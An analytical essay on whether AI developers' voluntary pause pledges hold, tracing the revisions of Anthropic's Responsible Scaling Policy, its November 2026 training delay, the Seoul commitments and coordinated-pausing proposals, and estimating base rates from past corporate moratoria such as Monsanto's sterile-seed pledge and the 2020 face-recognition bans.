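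Defenders of voluntary testing can reply that a law needs people who know how to test a model. A legislator can require developers to show that a model is safe, but somebody has to decide which tests count and run them on systems that change every few months. By May 2026, CAISI, the government's civilian testing centre, had completed more than 40 evaluations through agreements with developers, including some of unreleased advanced models. Under these agreements it received models with their safeguards reduced or removed, as NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes, and could test them in classified settings. If Congress passes a testing law, CAISI's staff will already have experience doing this work.

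This is a good argument for voluntary testing but a poor one for keeping the rules secret. CAISI has published its assessments of GLM-5.2, including its scores and test methods, so at least some of this work can be public. The NSA has a better reason to keep its hacking tests secret, since a developer could train a model to do badly on them. It could still publish the skill level at which a model is covered, how many models it has reviewed, and how many it has held back.

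The argument also depends on what the companies do when a bill appears. Gun makers who had negotiated over voluntary limits in early 2000 later got a law that shielded them from lawsuits. Anthropic called in June for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. A large company can support a law for selfish reasons, because it can afford to comply more easily than a small one. Even so, a requirement passed by Congress would survive a change of president better than a promise to the White House. The developers who signed the accord can show which they prefer when the FRONTIER Act or a similar bill comes to a vote.

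## Pledges to pause and what they bind a company to

The companies that signed the White House accord made promises about their future conduct. Such a promise may cost a company nothing at first, whereas refusing to sell a finished product costs it sales immediately. The American seed company Monsanto made such a promise on 4 October 1999, in a letter from its chief executive to Gordon Conway, president of the Rockefeller Foundation.

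*Open Letter From Monsanto CEO Robert B. Shapiro* (1999) committed the company not to sell seeds whose crops produce sterile seed. Farmers can't replant seed from such a crop, so they have to buy new seed every year. Opponents called the technology "Terminator". Conway had taken his concerns to Monsanto's board in June, and Shapiro wrote that other experts and the company's own growers had also influenced the decision.

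Monsanto had no sterile seeds to sell. The US Department of Agriculture and the seed company Delta & Pine Land had patented the technology, and Monsanto expected to acquire it through a merger. Shapiro said any sale was at least five years away, and he wasn't sure the technology would ever work commercially. The pledge therefore fails the first part of the test for restraint, whether the company could have sold the product, and would matter only if the technology worked.

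The letter also did not rule out a related approach. Monsanto held patents on techniques that leave the seed fertile, and had studied one that would switch off only the engineered trait that farmers pay extra for, which could protect its investment in much the same way. Shapiro promised only that Monsanto would wait for a full public discussion and answer the concerns people raised.

In 2005 and 2006, Monsanto described its 1999 promise not to sell sterile seeds as covering only food crops, although the 1999 letter contains no such limit. Its merger with Delta & Pine Land had fallen through, and Monsanto didn't own the technology until it bought the company in 2007. By then India and Brazil had passed laws against such seeds, and the members of the UN biodiversity convention had in 2000 recommended against approving field tests. No company appears to have sold the seeds anywhere by 2026.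 The pledge may have contributed, but so may the laws, the UN recommendation and the difficulty of making the technology work.

### The parts of a pause pledge

A pause pledge is a company's public statement that it will stop training or releasing models under stated conditions. Five questions help to show how much it binds the company:

- What triggers the pause?
- What does the company stop doing?
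- Who decides whether the trigger has occurred?
- What allows the company to resume?
- What happens if competitors carry on?

Anthropic wrote in an essay that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates" (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

Monsanto's letter is clear on the second question and gives no end date. But the company later described the promise more narrowly, so it also matters who can change a pledge's terms.

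### Anthropic's promise from 2023 to 2026

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted AI models into safety levels modelled on those laboratories use for dangerous germs, with stricter safeguards required at each higher level. The company committed to pause training or delay new models whenever it couldn't meet the requirements for the next level. It adopted the policy unilaterally, and in *Responsible Capability Scaling* it called the commitment to pause or delay perhaps the policy's most notable part.

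Under the policy, Anthropic would test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch other improvements. It aimed to design the tests to give a warning well before a model became dangerous. If a test gave a warning and the next level's safeguards weren't ready, the company would stop training and investigate. If the test had been too cautious, the company could resume training once it had written a better one. Otherwise, training had to wait for the safeguards. If the model had already passed the next level, staff would lock down its weights and executives would consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

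Under the policy, Anthropic could not cite competitors' behaviour as a reason to carry on. A footnote excluded other companies' language models from the existing level of risk, because otherwise each company could use the others' dangerous models to justify its own. The policy allowed a substantial loosening in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, but Anthropic would consult governments first.

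Anthropic renewed the commitment in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), but it allowed up to six months between full assessments and dropped the fixed safety buffer for its tests. It also admitted that its latest tests had been three days late and that one set had not been designed around the required buffer. In May 2025, it activated the third level's safeguards and excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers those safeguards had to stop, on the grounds that the risks at that level didn't call for protection against such insiders.

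On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the unilateral promise. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to meet the highest security requirements alone. The company could have relaxed those requirements, but thought that would go against the policy's purpose. An Anthropic executive also told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

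The table compares the first version with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July.

| Question | 2023 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a pause? | A model outgrows the safeguards that Anthropic has ready | Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and either no competitor is close or every competitor with such a model can show that it is safe |
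| What stops? | Training, release or both | Development and release, for as long as needed |
| Who decides? | Anthropic | Anthropic, with outside experts commenting on some of its risk reports |
| What ends the pause? | The required safeguards are in place | Anthropic can make a strong case for safety, matches its competitors' safety, or no longer has a significant lead |
| What if competitors carry on? | The pause continues, except in an extreme emergency | Anthropic has no obligation to pause if they are close behind and lack strong safeguards |

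Anthropic no longer promises to pause regardless of what other developers do. It now separates the safeguards it plans to adopt on its own from those it recommends for the whole industry, and it writes of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." In April 2026, it clarified in its policy that it was free to pause even when the policy didn't require it, and five days later it used that freedom to withhold Mythos Preview.

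Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. In its defence, Anthropic had always said it would revise the policy, and it explained the change publicly. The board could, and still can, amend the policy after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. But Anthropic had promised to stop even if others didn't, and such a promise has value only when others don't stop. Anthropic withdrew it because it thought others probably wouldn't.

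### The threshold Anthropic met in November

Anthropic considers a model "highly capable" if it can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. A model can meet this threshold if the company observes or expects the rate of AI progress to double, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in compute, doubling the rate would produce two years' progress in one, equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

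On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found the statement in an amended stock-market filing but found no separate announcement. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had calculated that Anthropic's unpublished figures for the summer implied progress at 1.97 times the earlier rate. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by 15 July.

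Meeting the threshold didn't require Anthropic to stop anything. Its plans for this stage include ambitious security research, detailed records of its AI development, and more thorough tests of how its models behave. Anthropic must pause only if one of the two conditions about competitors holds, and neither seems to. Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic can hardly have clear evidence that no competitor is close. The other condition requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor's safeguards.

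The first version of the policy might have been more demanding. In 2023, Anthropic guessed that the fourth safety level would include models whose weights would massively boost a malicious AI programme, and it promised not to train such a model without the right safeguards. But it left that level undefined, so nobody can be certain that the old policy would have required a pause in November.

Anthropic also controls the wording of the threshold, which it revised in April and again in July. After the July change, the threshold doesn't count as met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if AI has made it dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. The company argues that such a trend would probably continue instead of accelerating. That distinction is reasonable, but whether the threshold is met still depends on a definition that the company can change.

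### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Seoul commitments

Anthropic credits its first policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards before release for models with "High" capability, and during development for those that reached "Critical". It also allowed OpenAI to relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment, and it would have to keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

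Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, provided for pausing development or release, or adding precautions, if a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready. In 2025, the company added that whether it adopted these measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. In 2023, Anthropic had refused to make its policy conditional in this way, but it moved in the same direction in 2026.

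The commitments that 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 are stricter as written. The signatories, who included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Z.AI, promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below certain thresholds. The promise makes no exception for what competitors do. But each company sets its own thresholds, and no outside body can enforce the promise. A company could define its threshold in terms of the risk its model adds to what is already available, and that added risk shrinks each time a competitor releases something dangerous.

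### What Anthropic did in November

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had already delayed pretraining its next model from November to January and paused general releases of new advanced models. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research to improve later models (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

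Amodei attributed the delay to a higher standard that Anthropic had recently set itself for security and alignment (how reliably a model acts as its developers and users intend). The company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Anthropic decided when to begin the delay and, because no published test determines whether it should be satisfied, also decides when to end it.

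The company was under pressure, as Monsanto had been. Nolan reports that more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day of its stock-market debut to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

Part of the training delay had already happened by the time of the announcement, whereas the promises in the Responsible Scaling Policy concern situations that may never arise. But outsiders can't check when the training would otherwise have begun. A reader of StanislavKrym's post argued that an employee would expose a fake pause, which is plausible but depends on someone being willing to risk their job.

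The waiting period has a clear length, but Anthropic will decide which models advance the frontier. In the same essay, Amodei proposed a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. The wait in Anthropic's experiment is a sixth to a quarter as long.

Amodei also wants the law to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security, the Associated Press reported. This proposal closely resembles the rule Anthropic set for itself in 2023. The company still seems to support the rule, as long as it applies to everyone. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

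### How much time the delays buy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a much longer slowdown, has modelled the effects of these measures. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median estimates:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
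| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The group estimates that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, although it thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is so small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Staff can keep improving their methods with existing models, and the pretraining that begins in January will benefit from what they have learned.

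A waiting period slows the research itself, and the delays can add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each new model lets researchers work twice as fast as the one before. If they have to use the old model for 14 days, they do only 7 days' worth of work at the new pace, so each wait sets them back a week. Four such models in a row would set them back four weeks.

The estimates for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement in a model, which Lifland calls generous. Applying the wait only to major releases would probably gain less time. The figures are medians from wide distributions and depend on the group's model of how AI speeds up AI research.

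They also measure only how much later the capabilities arrive. Amodei's stated purpose was to improve security and alignment, so the delay could be worthwhile even if it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two days. Six weeks may be enough to make the weights considerably harder to steal. That would depend on what Anthropic's security staff finished before training began, which outside evaluators with access to the company could check.

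### Does a lone pause only change who leads?

Anthropic says it won't stop completely by itself. In the essay that Felstead quotes, it wrote that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" but would not create the wider discussion that is missing. If the least cautious developers caught up, everyone could be less safe. Felstead gives a precedent from 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, asked AI companies to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its open letter, but no company paused, since none could be confident that the others would.

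One reader of StanislavKrym's post put rough numbers on the argument. If AI has an 80% chance of turning out well when a careful company builds it quickly, but only 60% when anyone else does, the careful company shouldn't give up its lead. But the same numbers can justify a limited delay. Suppose the delay raises the careful company's chance of success from 80% to 85%, and x is the probability that it hands the lead to someone else. The overall chance of a good outcome is then

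0.85(1 − x) + 0.60x = 0.85 − 0.25x

which is above 0.80 as long as x is below 20%. A six-week delay by a company with a lead of several months might meet that condition, whereas a two-year stop would almost certainly fail it. Amodei can therefore consistently delay one training run while calling a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

A weakness of the argument is that every company can use it. Felstead points out that each developer may believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. They can't all be right. Outsiders also can't easily check whether a company is as careful as it thinks, which makes the 80% and the 60% suspect.

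A pause by the leading company may also slow the companies behind it. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Followers learn from the leader's models, partly through distillation, and would have less to learn from if the leader stopped releasing new ones. This would do little to slow a competitor such as OpenAI, which can make its own advances, but it could matter more for developers further behind.

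Amodei's answer is his "Race to the Top" theory. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in these practices. But he admits in a footnote that this also works, less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts the strategy because Anthropic's example also encourages others to race towards superintelligence, and he thinks its safety standards are far too low to justify that. If a company in second place still has influence, losing the lead matters less than Anthropic suggests.

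Lifland agrees that one company or country can't solve the problem by slowing down on its own. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. But he concludes that AI research should pause as soon as possible while the two countries negotiate, partly to show China that the United States is serious. He would resume development, as slowly as possible, only if China seemed determined to race regardless. He and Amodei disagree mainly about whether a pause would make a deal with China more likely and how long it would take to make AI safe.

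### Pausing together

OpenAI also wants to pace the frontier, Mowshowitz notes, and Anthropic has written that it expects it would slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. What they lack is an arrangement for doing it together. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed one in September 2023, with five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
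2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing that model and similar ones, and restricts access to any similar models already in use.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models. Nobody publishes related research.
4. The developers investigate the capability and add safeguards.
5. Work resumes only when the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

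At present, a developer that finds a danger and stops may lose its lead. The scheme would remove this penalty, one of the main ones for honest testing, by requiring competitors to stop similar work too.

The hardest part is deciding what counts as failure. Alaga and Schuett don't set the thresholds or define which models are "similar" enough to pause. A trailing developer with a smaller model could use the pause to catch up. The scheme also requires developers to keep frontier weights private, because they can't restrict access to a model that people have already downloaded. Z.AI and Moonshot AI would have to stop releasing their frontier weights before they could take part.

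Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree with one another to pause, hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any of their models failed the auditor's tests, or pause because a law required it.

The second and third versions are risky because American antitrust law bars competitors from agreeing to restrict their output. A court might treat a joint pause as illegal without considering its safety benefits. Felstead sees little danger for a company that pauses by itself, since there is no agreement. But the notification, verification and penalties that would make a joint pause effective would also help prove that an agreement exists. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could reduce the uncertainty by issuing new guidance. A law requiring developers to stop at certain thresholds would largely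 remove the problem, because companies would be pausing to comply with the law rather than by agreement with each other.

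## What the record of past moratoria says about AI pause pledges

Anthropic's promise to pause even if its competitors carried on lasted 29 months. We can judge whether that was unusual by counting how many other companies kept their promises to withhold something.

Forecasters call such a set of past cases a reference class. Someone planning a railway line, for instance, can first check how far over budget earlier lines went, then look at the details of the new one. The past cases give a starting estimate, called the base rate, which the forecaster then adjusts for whatever makes the new case different. People who skip the first step tend to be too confident, because they can usually find reasons why their own project will stay within budget.

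The main difficulty is choosing the reference class. Anthropic's November training delay could be classed as a corporate moratorium, a software delay, or a promise by a newly public company. Those classes probably have very different base rates, and the method provides no rule for choosing among them. A narrower class resembles the new case more closely but contains fewer examples.

### Four more cases

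In May 2004 Monsanto shelved a wheat that could survive its weedkiller Roundup. The company gave business reasons (Monsanto, 2004). The area planted with spring wheat in the United States and Canada had fallen by nearly 25% since 1997, and only some growers stood to gain from the new variety. Monsanto had spent less than $5 million on wheat that year, under 1% of its research budget. It also cited a lack of agreement within the wheat industry. The Independent's *Monsanto abandons its plans to sell GM wheat* reports that Canadian farmers had told the company they were worried about their markets in Europe and Japan.

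Nobody sold genetically modified wheat until 2020, when farmers in Argentina began growing a drought-resistant variety from the company Bioceres (Rafiei, Wiersma and colleagues, 2024, *Facts, uncertainties, and opportunities in wheat molecular improvement*). The variety also tolerates a weedkiller other than Roundup (*From convention to innovation*). Rafiei and colleagues blame the long gap on reluctant consumers and the resulting trade barriers, which also discouraged private research. Monsanto's decision therefore fails the test for restraint, since a seller who didn't care about harm would also have dropped a crop that growers couldn't export.

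Google made its promise in 2018, after an outcry over its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. It did not renew the contract and promised not to develop weapons or certain surveillance systems, according to *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) by EPIC, an American privacy group. The pledge set Google apart from Amazon and Microsoft, as DeepLearning.AI noted in *Google revises AI principles lifting ban on weapons and surveillance applications*, so the Pentagon still had other large suppliers. Google removed the promise more than six years later, on 4 February 2025, about two weeks after Donald Trump returned to office (Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025)).

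Meta announced in November 2021 that it would shut down Facebook's system for recognising people in users' photographs and delete the face data of more than a billion people. In October 2024 it began testing face recognition again, to catch scam advertisements that use celebrities' faces and to help people regain access to their accounts. Whether Meta broke its promise depends on exactly what it had promised. It has not brought back the old photo-tagging system, and in 2021 it had said that face recognition could still be useful for checking identity.

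In October 2022 six robot makers, including Boston Dynamics, promised in an open letter not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others to do so. Ghost Robotics, which makes a similar four-legged robot, did not sign. A year earlier, a gun company had exhibited a rifle mounted on a Ghost Robotics machine.

### A count of 17 moratoria

The table adds these four to the earlier cases. "Kept" means that five years later the company, or whoever took over the product, was still withholding what the company had said it would. "Scarcer" means that at least some of the refused buyers then had real trouble getting the product, even if the company's refusal wasn't the only reason. The table leaves out withheld AI models because the count is meant to help predict what will happen to them.

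| Year | Company and product | Kept for five years | Made the product scarcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Monsanto, sterile seeds | Yes | Yes |
| 2000 | Smith & Wesson, limits on gun sales | No | No |
| 2004 | Monsanto, herbicide-tolerant wheat | Yes | Yes |
| 2011 | Hospira, thiopental | Yes | Yes |
| 2011 | Lundbeck, pentobarbital for executions | Yes | Yes |
| 2012 | Dick's, assault-style rifles | No | No |
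| 2015 | Walmart, AR-15 rifles | Yes | No |
| 2016 | Pfizer, drugs for executions | Yes | No |
| 2018 | Dick's, assault-style rifles again | Yes | No |
| 2018 | Google, AI for weapons | Yes | No |
| 2019 | Axon, face recognition on body cameras | Yes | Yes |
| 2019 | Walmart, handgun ammunition | Yes | No |
| 2020 | IBM, general-purpose face recognition | Yes | No |
| 2020 | Amazon, face recognition for police | Yes | No |
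| 2020 | Microsoft, face recognition for police | Yes | No |
| 2021 | Facebook, face recognition | No | No |
| 2022 | Six robot makers, armed robots | Too early | No |

Some of these codes are generous. For the three face recognition promises of 2020, "yes" means only that no clear breach is known, since nobody outside the companies checks. Lundbeck gets a "yes" for scarcity because of states like Louisiana, although Texas kept getting the drug.

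An old rule, due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, turns a count like this into a forecast. If k of n past cases turned out a certain way, the chance that the next one will is

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule in effect adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. This stops a short run of luck from producing certainty, so three successes out of three give 80% rather than 100%.

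Sixteen of the 17 moratoria are old enough to judge, and companies kept 13 of those for at least five years. This gives a base rate for keeping a promise of (13 + 1) / (16 + 2), or 78%. Five of the 17 made the product scarcer, which gives a base rate of (5 + 1) / (17 + 2), or 32%. The buyers that companies refused could usually still get the product.

Both figures depend on judgments that others could reasonably make differently. Four of the 17 cases weren't really restraint: Monsanto had no sterile seeds to sell, Italy forced Hospira to act, and the wheat and Walmart's AR-15 sales were dropped for commercial reasons. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft acted within four days of one another under the same pressure, so they may be closer to one case than three. Google and Axon both held back for more than five years but have since reversed course, at least in part.

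| Cases counted | Kept | Made scarcer |
|---|---|---|
| All 17, as coded | 14/18 = 78% | 6/19 = 32% |
| Without the four that weren't restraint | 10/14 = 71% | 3/15 = 20% |
| Also treating June 2020 as one case | 8/12 = 67% | 3/13 = 23% |
| Also counting Google and Axon as broken, and Axon's effect as unproven | 6/12 = 50% | 2/13 = 15% |
| All 17, but with Facebook as kept and Pfizer as effective | 15/18 = 83% | 7/19 = 37% |

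The base rate for keeping a promise lies between 50% and 83%, and the rate for making the product scarcer between 15% and 37%. Even these ranges are too narrow. If the 17 cases were a random sample and all coded correctly, chance alone would give a 90% range of about 60% to 92% for the first figure and 16% to 50% for the second. But the cases were hand-picked, and they are mostly American and all well documented, so they can support only a rough range.

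### The cases nobody hears about

A company that decides against a product because it would do harm has no reason to announce the decision. Matthijs Maas, who studies the law and governance of AI, made a similar argument about technology in general in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). He lists dozens of technologies that were delayed, abandoned or never built, though many people at the time thought them inevitable. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons meant to spread "death dust". Most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered came to nothing.

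Maas thinks we undercount such cases for two reasons. First, people remember new weapons and failed treaties easily, but a machine that was never built gets little mention in the historical record. Second, when people do come across an abandoned technology, they tend to assume that it would never have worked and that its developers would have rushed to build it if they had thought it would.

This kind of selection can badly distort a base rate. In a hypothetical example, companies attempt restraint 100 times and succeed 80 times. If the public hears about one in ten of the successes and nine in ten of the failures, the known record contains 8 successes and 18 failures, which gives a success rate of 31% instead of 80%.

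It is hard to say how much of this applies to corporate moratoria. Maas's examples are mostly government decisions, and he grants that many had little to do with caution. The Soviet Union cancelled an early internet, for example, and nuclear-powered aircraft were abandoned because of cost as well as risk. A list of everything that was never built would include bad ideas and projects lost to bureaucratic feuds alongside cases of restraint, much as the table groups Lundbeck's sedative with Monsanto's wheat. Companies can also break promises quietly, and those failures go unrecorded too.

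The well-known cases are also unusual because they became known through public conflict. Protests preceded the face recognition announcements, campaigners pressured the drug makers, and gun owners boycotted Smith & Wesson. Outside pressure can hold a company to its promise, since someone will notice a breach, or it can punish the company for making the promise. A quiet promise faces neither kind of pressure, so the table can't show how such promises fare.

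For AI, the most important bias in this record is probably that companies tend to make promises that cost them little, which partly explains why they keep so many of them. Refusing to supply prisons cost Lundbeck very little, and Dick's gave up only a small share of its revenue. Monsanto had no revenue from either of the seeds it withheld.

A frontier developer that stopped training and releasing models would be giving up its main product. Only Smith & Wesson, which sold little besides guns, risked anything comparable, and its agreement collapsed. If that is the only comparable case, the rule of succession gives such a pledge a 33% chance of holding, (0 + 1) / (1 + 2), but nearly all of that figure comes from the imaginary cases the rule adds. A developer that promises to block one harmful use, such as writing exploits, gives up much less, so its pledge belongs with the cases where companies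 gave up less.

Maas doesn't expect restraint to be easy for AI either. Past technologies were easier to give up when their payoff was distant and uncertain and there was nothing profitable to sell in the meantime, when a single institution controlled them, or when the public disliked them. He finds these conditions weaker or absent in AI. He wrote this in August 2022, before ChatGPT, and developers have since earned tens of billions of dollars from the models they have built along the way.

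### How AI companies have kept their promises so far

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines the commitments that seven companies made in July 2023 and nine others made later. The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company tests its models with outside experts. Two researchers separately answered each question for each company, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

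The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple, which had joined only in July 2024, came last with 13%. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which helps to sell them. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights, and the average there was about 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but the individual scores fit only the lower figure.)

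A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security. Some of the high scores are also uninformative. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, several of them because they make no models that produce either. The study also can't show whether a company did something because it had promised to or would have done it anyway. None of the eight commitments was a promise to pause, so a good score is weak evidence that a company would keep one.

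The Seoul commitments of May 2024 come closer to a pause pledge because they include a promise to stop. Signatories also agreed to publish a safety framework. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, checked 16 of the companies just after the deadline of 10 February 2025. Ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Six got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-.

More frameworks appeared later. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of these documents, shows 12 from the companies that signed, which by then numbered 20. Of the other eight, six had published no framework, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts all eight as having broken the promise. Two in five companies had therefore not kept the easiest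 of their commitments, which was to publish a document.

The frameworks themselves are vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores are not only due to applying older industries' standards to a young one. Many frameworks say that the company "may consider" a step such as pausing, and they often leave unclear who would decide. Some became weaker between versions without explanation.

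Stelling and colleagues did the study at SaferAI, which campaigns for stricter risk management. They scored the text of the companies' frameworks, not the companies' conduct, so a company with a thin framework may still be careful in practice. But if a company writes only that it may consider pausing, nobody can show that it broke its framework.

The most recent audit is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.AI and Alibaba got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got better than a D+ in the area covering plans to prevent a catastrophe.

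For pause pledges, the grades matter less than the finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally as their models approached dangerous thresholds. A forecaster could count these as four failures out of four, and Laplace's rule of succession would then give a (0 + 1) / (4 + 2), or 17%, chance that a pledge holds. But the companies watch one another, and several cited competitors as a reason, so the four may be closer to one case. Counting them as one brings the estimate back to (0 + 1) / (1 + 2), or 33%.

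Counting recent promises also exaggerates the failure rate, because a company can break a five-year promise in its first year but can't have kept it until all five years have passed. Every Seoul promise that a company is still keeping will count as "too early" until May 2029, while broken ones already count as failures.

The Index's experts weighed the indicators as they saw fit, the institute could not verify what companies told it, and four of the nine companies didn't answer its survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute has long pressed for drastic action on AI risk and that several of the experts share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises open-weight models, whose users can add their own safeguards. These objections apply more to the grades than to the finding about pause pledges, which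 anyone can check by comparing old and new versions of the companies' policies. The evidence also ends almost six months before Anthropic delayed its training run, which was the first time the company had visibly done something like what it used to promise.

### Two readings of the record

One reading of this record is that AI pause pledges will erode. A company gives up little when it makes such a pledge, because the dangerous model doesn't exist yet, but it gives up much more just as the pledge begins to matter. Lundbeck gave up about as much in the fifth year of its refusal as in the first. Anthropic would have given up far more by pausing in 2026 than in 2023, and it has revised its policy repeatedly since making the pledge. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions from September 2023 on, five of them from 2026. Not every revision loosened the policy, but a company that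 can revise its pledge this easily seldom has to break it, because it can change the terms instead.

Others would say that AI pledges should be treated as a separate category, because many are now conditional on what competitors do and some delays last only weeks. A five-year test is of little use for judging a 14-day delay. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 is a better guide to short delays. The company kept to its schedule for nine months, even after others had published similar models.

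California's SB 53 now requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation, as Stelling and colleagues note. No such law backed Google's promise on weapons or Axon's on body cameras. But it is unclear what counts as a violation, and developers can still amend their frameworks. The maximum fine per violation is also small for the largest developers, equal to about 18 minutes of revenue at the annualised rate of $30 billion that Anthropic had last spring.

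There is a sound case for treating AI pause pledges as a separate class from past moratoria, but it doesn't make their outlook much better. The differences that make a pledge easier to keep, such as an exception for when competitors don't pause, also make it worth less. If every developer promised to pause only when all the others did, they could all keep that promise for decades without ever pausing. The share of promises kept would rise, but it would no longer measure how much developers held back.

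The older record is a fair starting point for judging a company's promise to block one harmful use while selling everything else, and the company will probably keep that promise for some years. The table shows low rates of the ability becoming scarce, and even those may be too high for AI, given how quickly open-weight models follow. If one frontier developer promised to stop its main work for as long as necessary, whatever its competitors did, the chance of the promise lasting five years would probably be well below one half. That estimate is a judgement based on one gun maker and four AI companies, so a single clear counterexample should change it considerably.

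No company in the table kept a promise about its main product at a real cost, but Anthropic could do so with its November pause on general releases. It will have done so if a competitor releases a better model during the pause and takes a noticeable share of Anthropic's customers, and the company still waits until its safeguards are ready.
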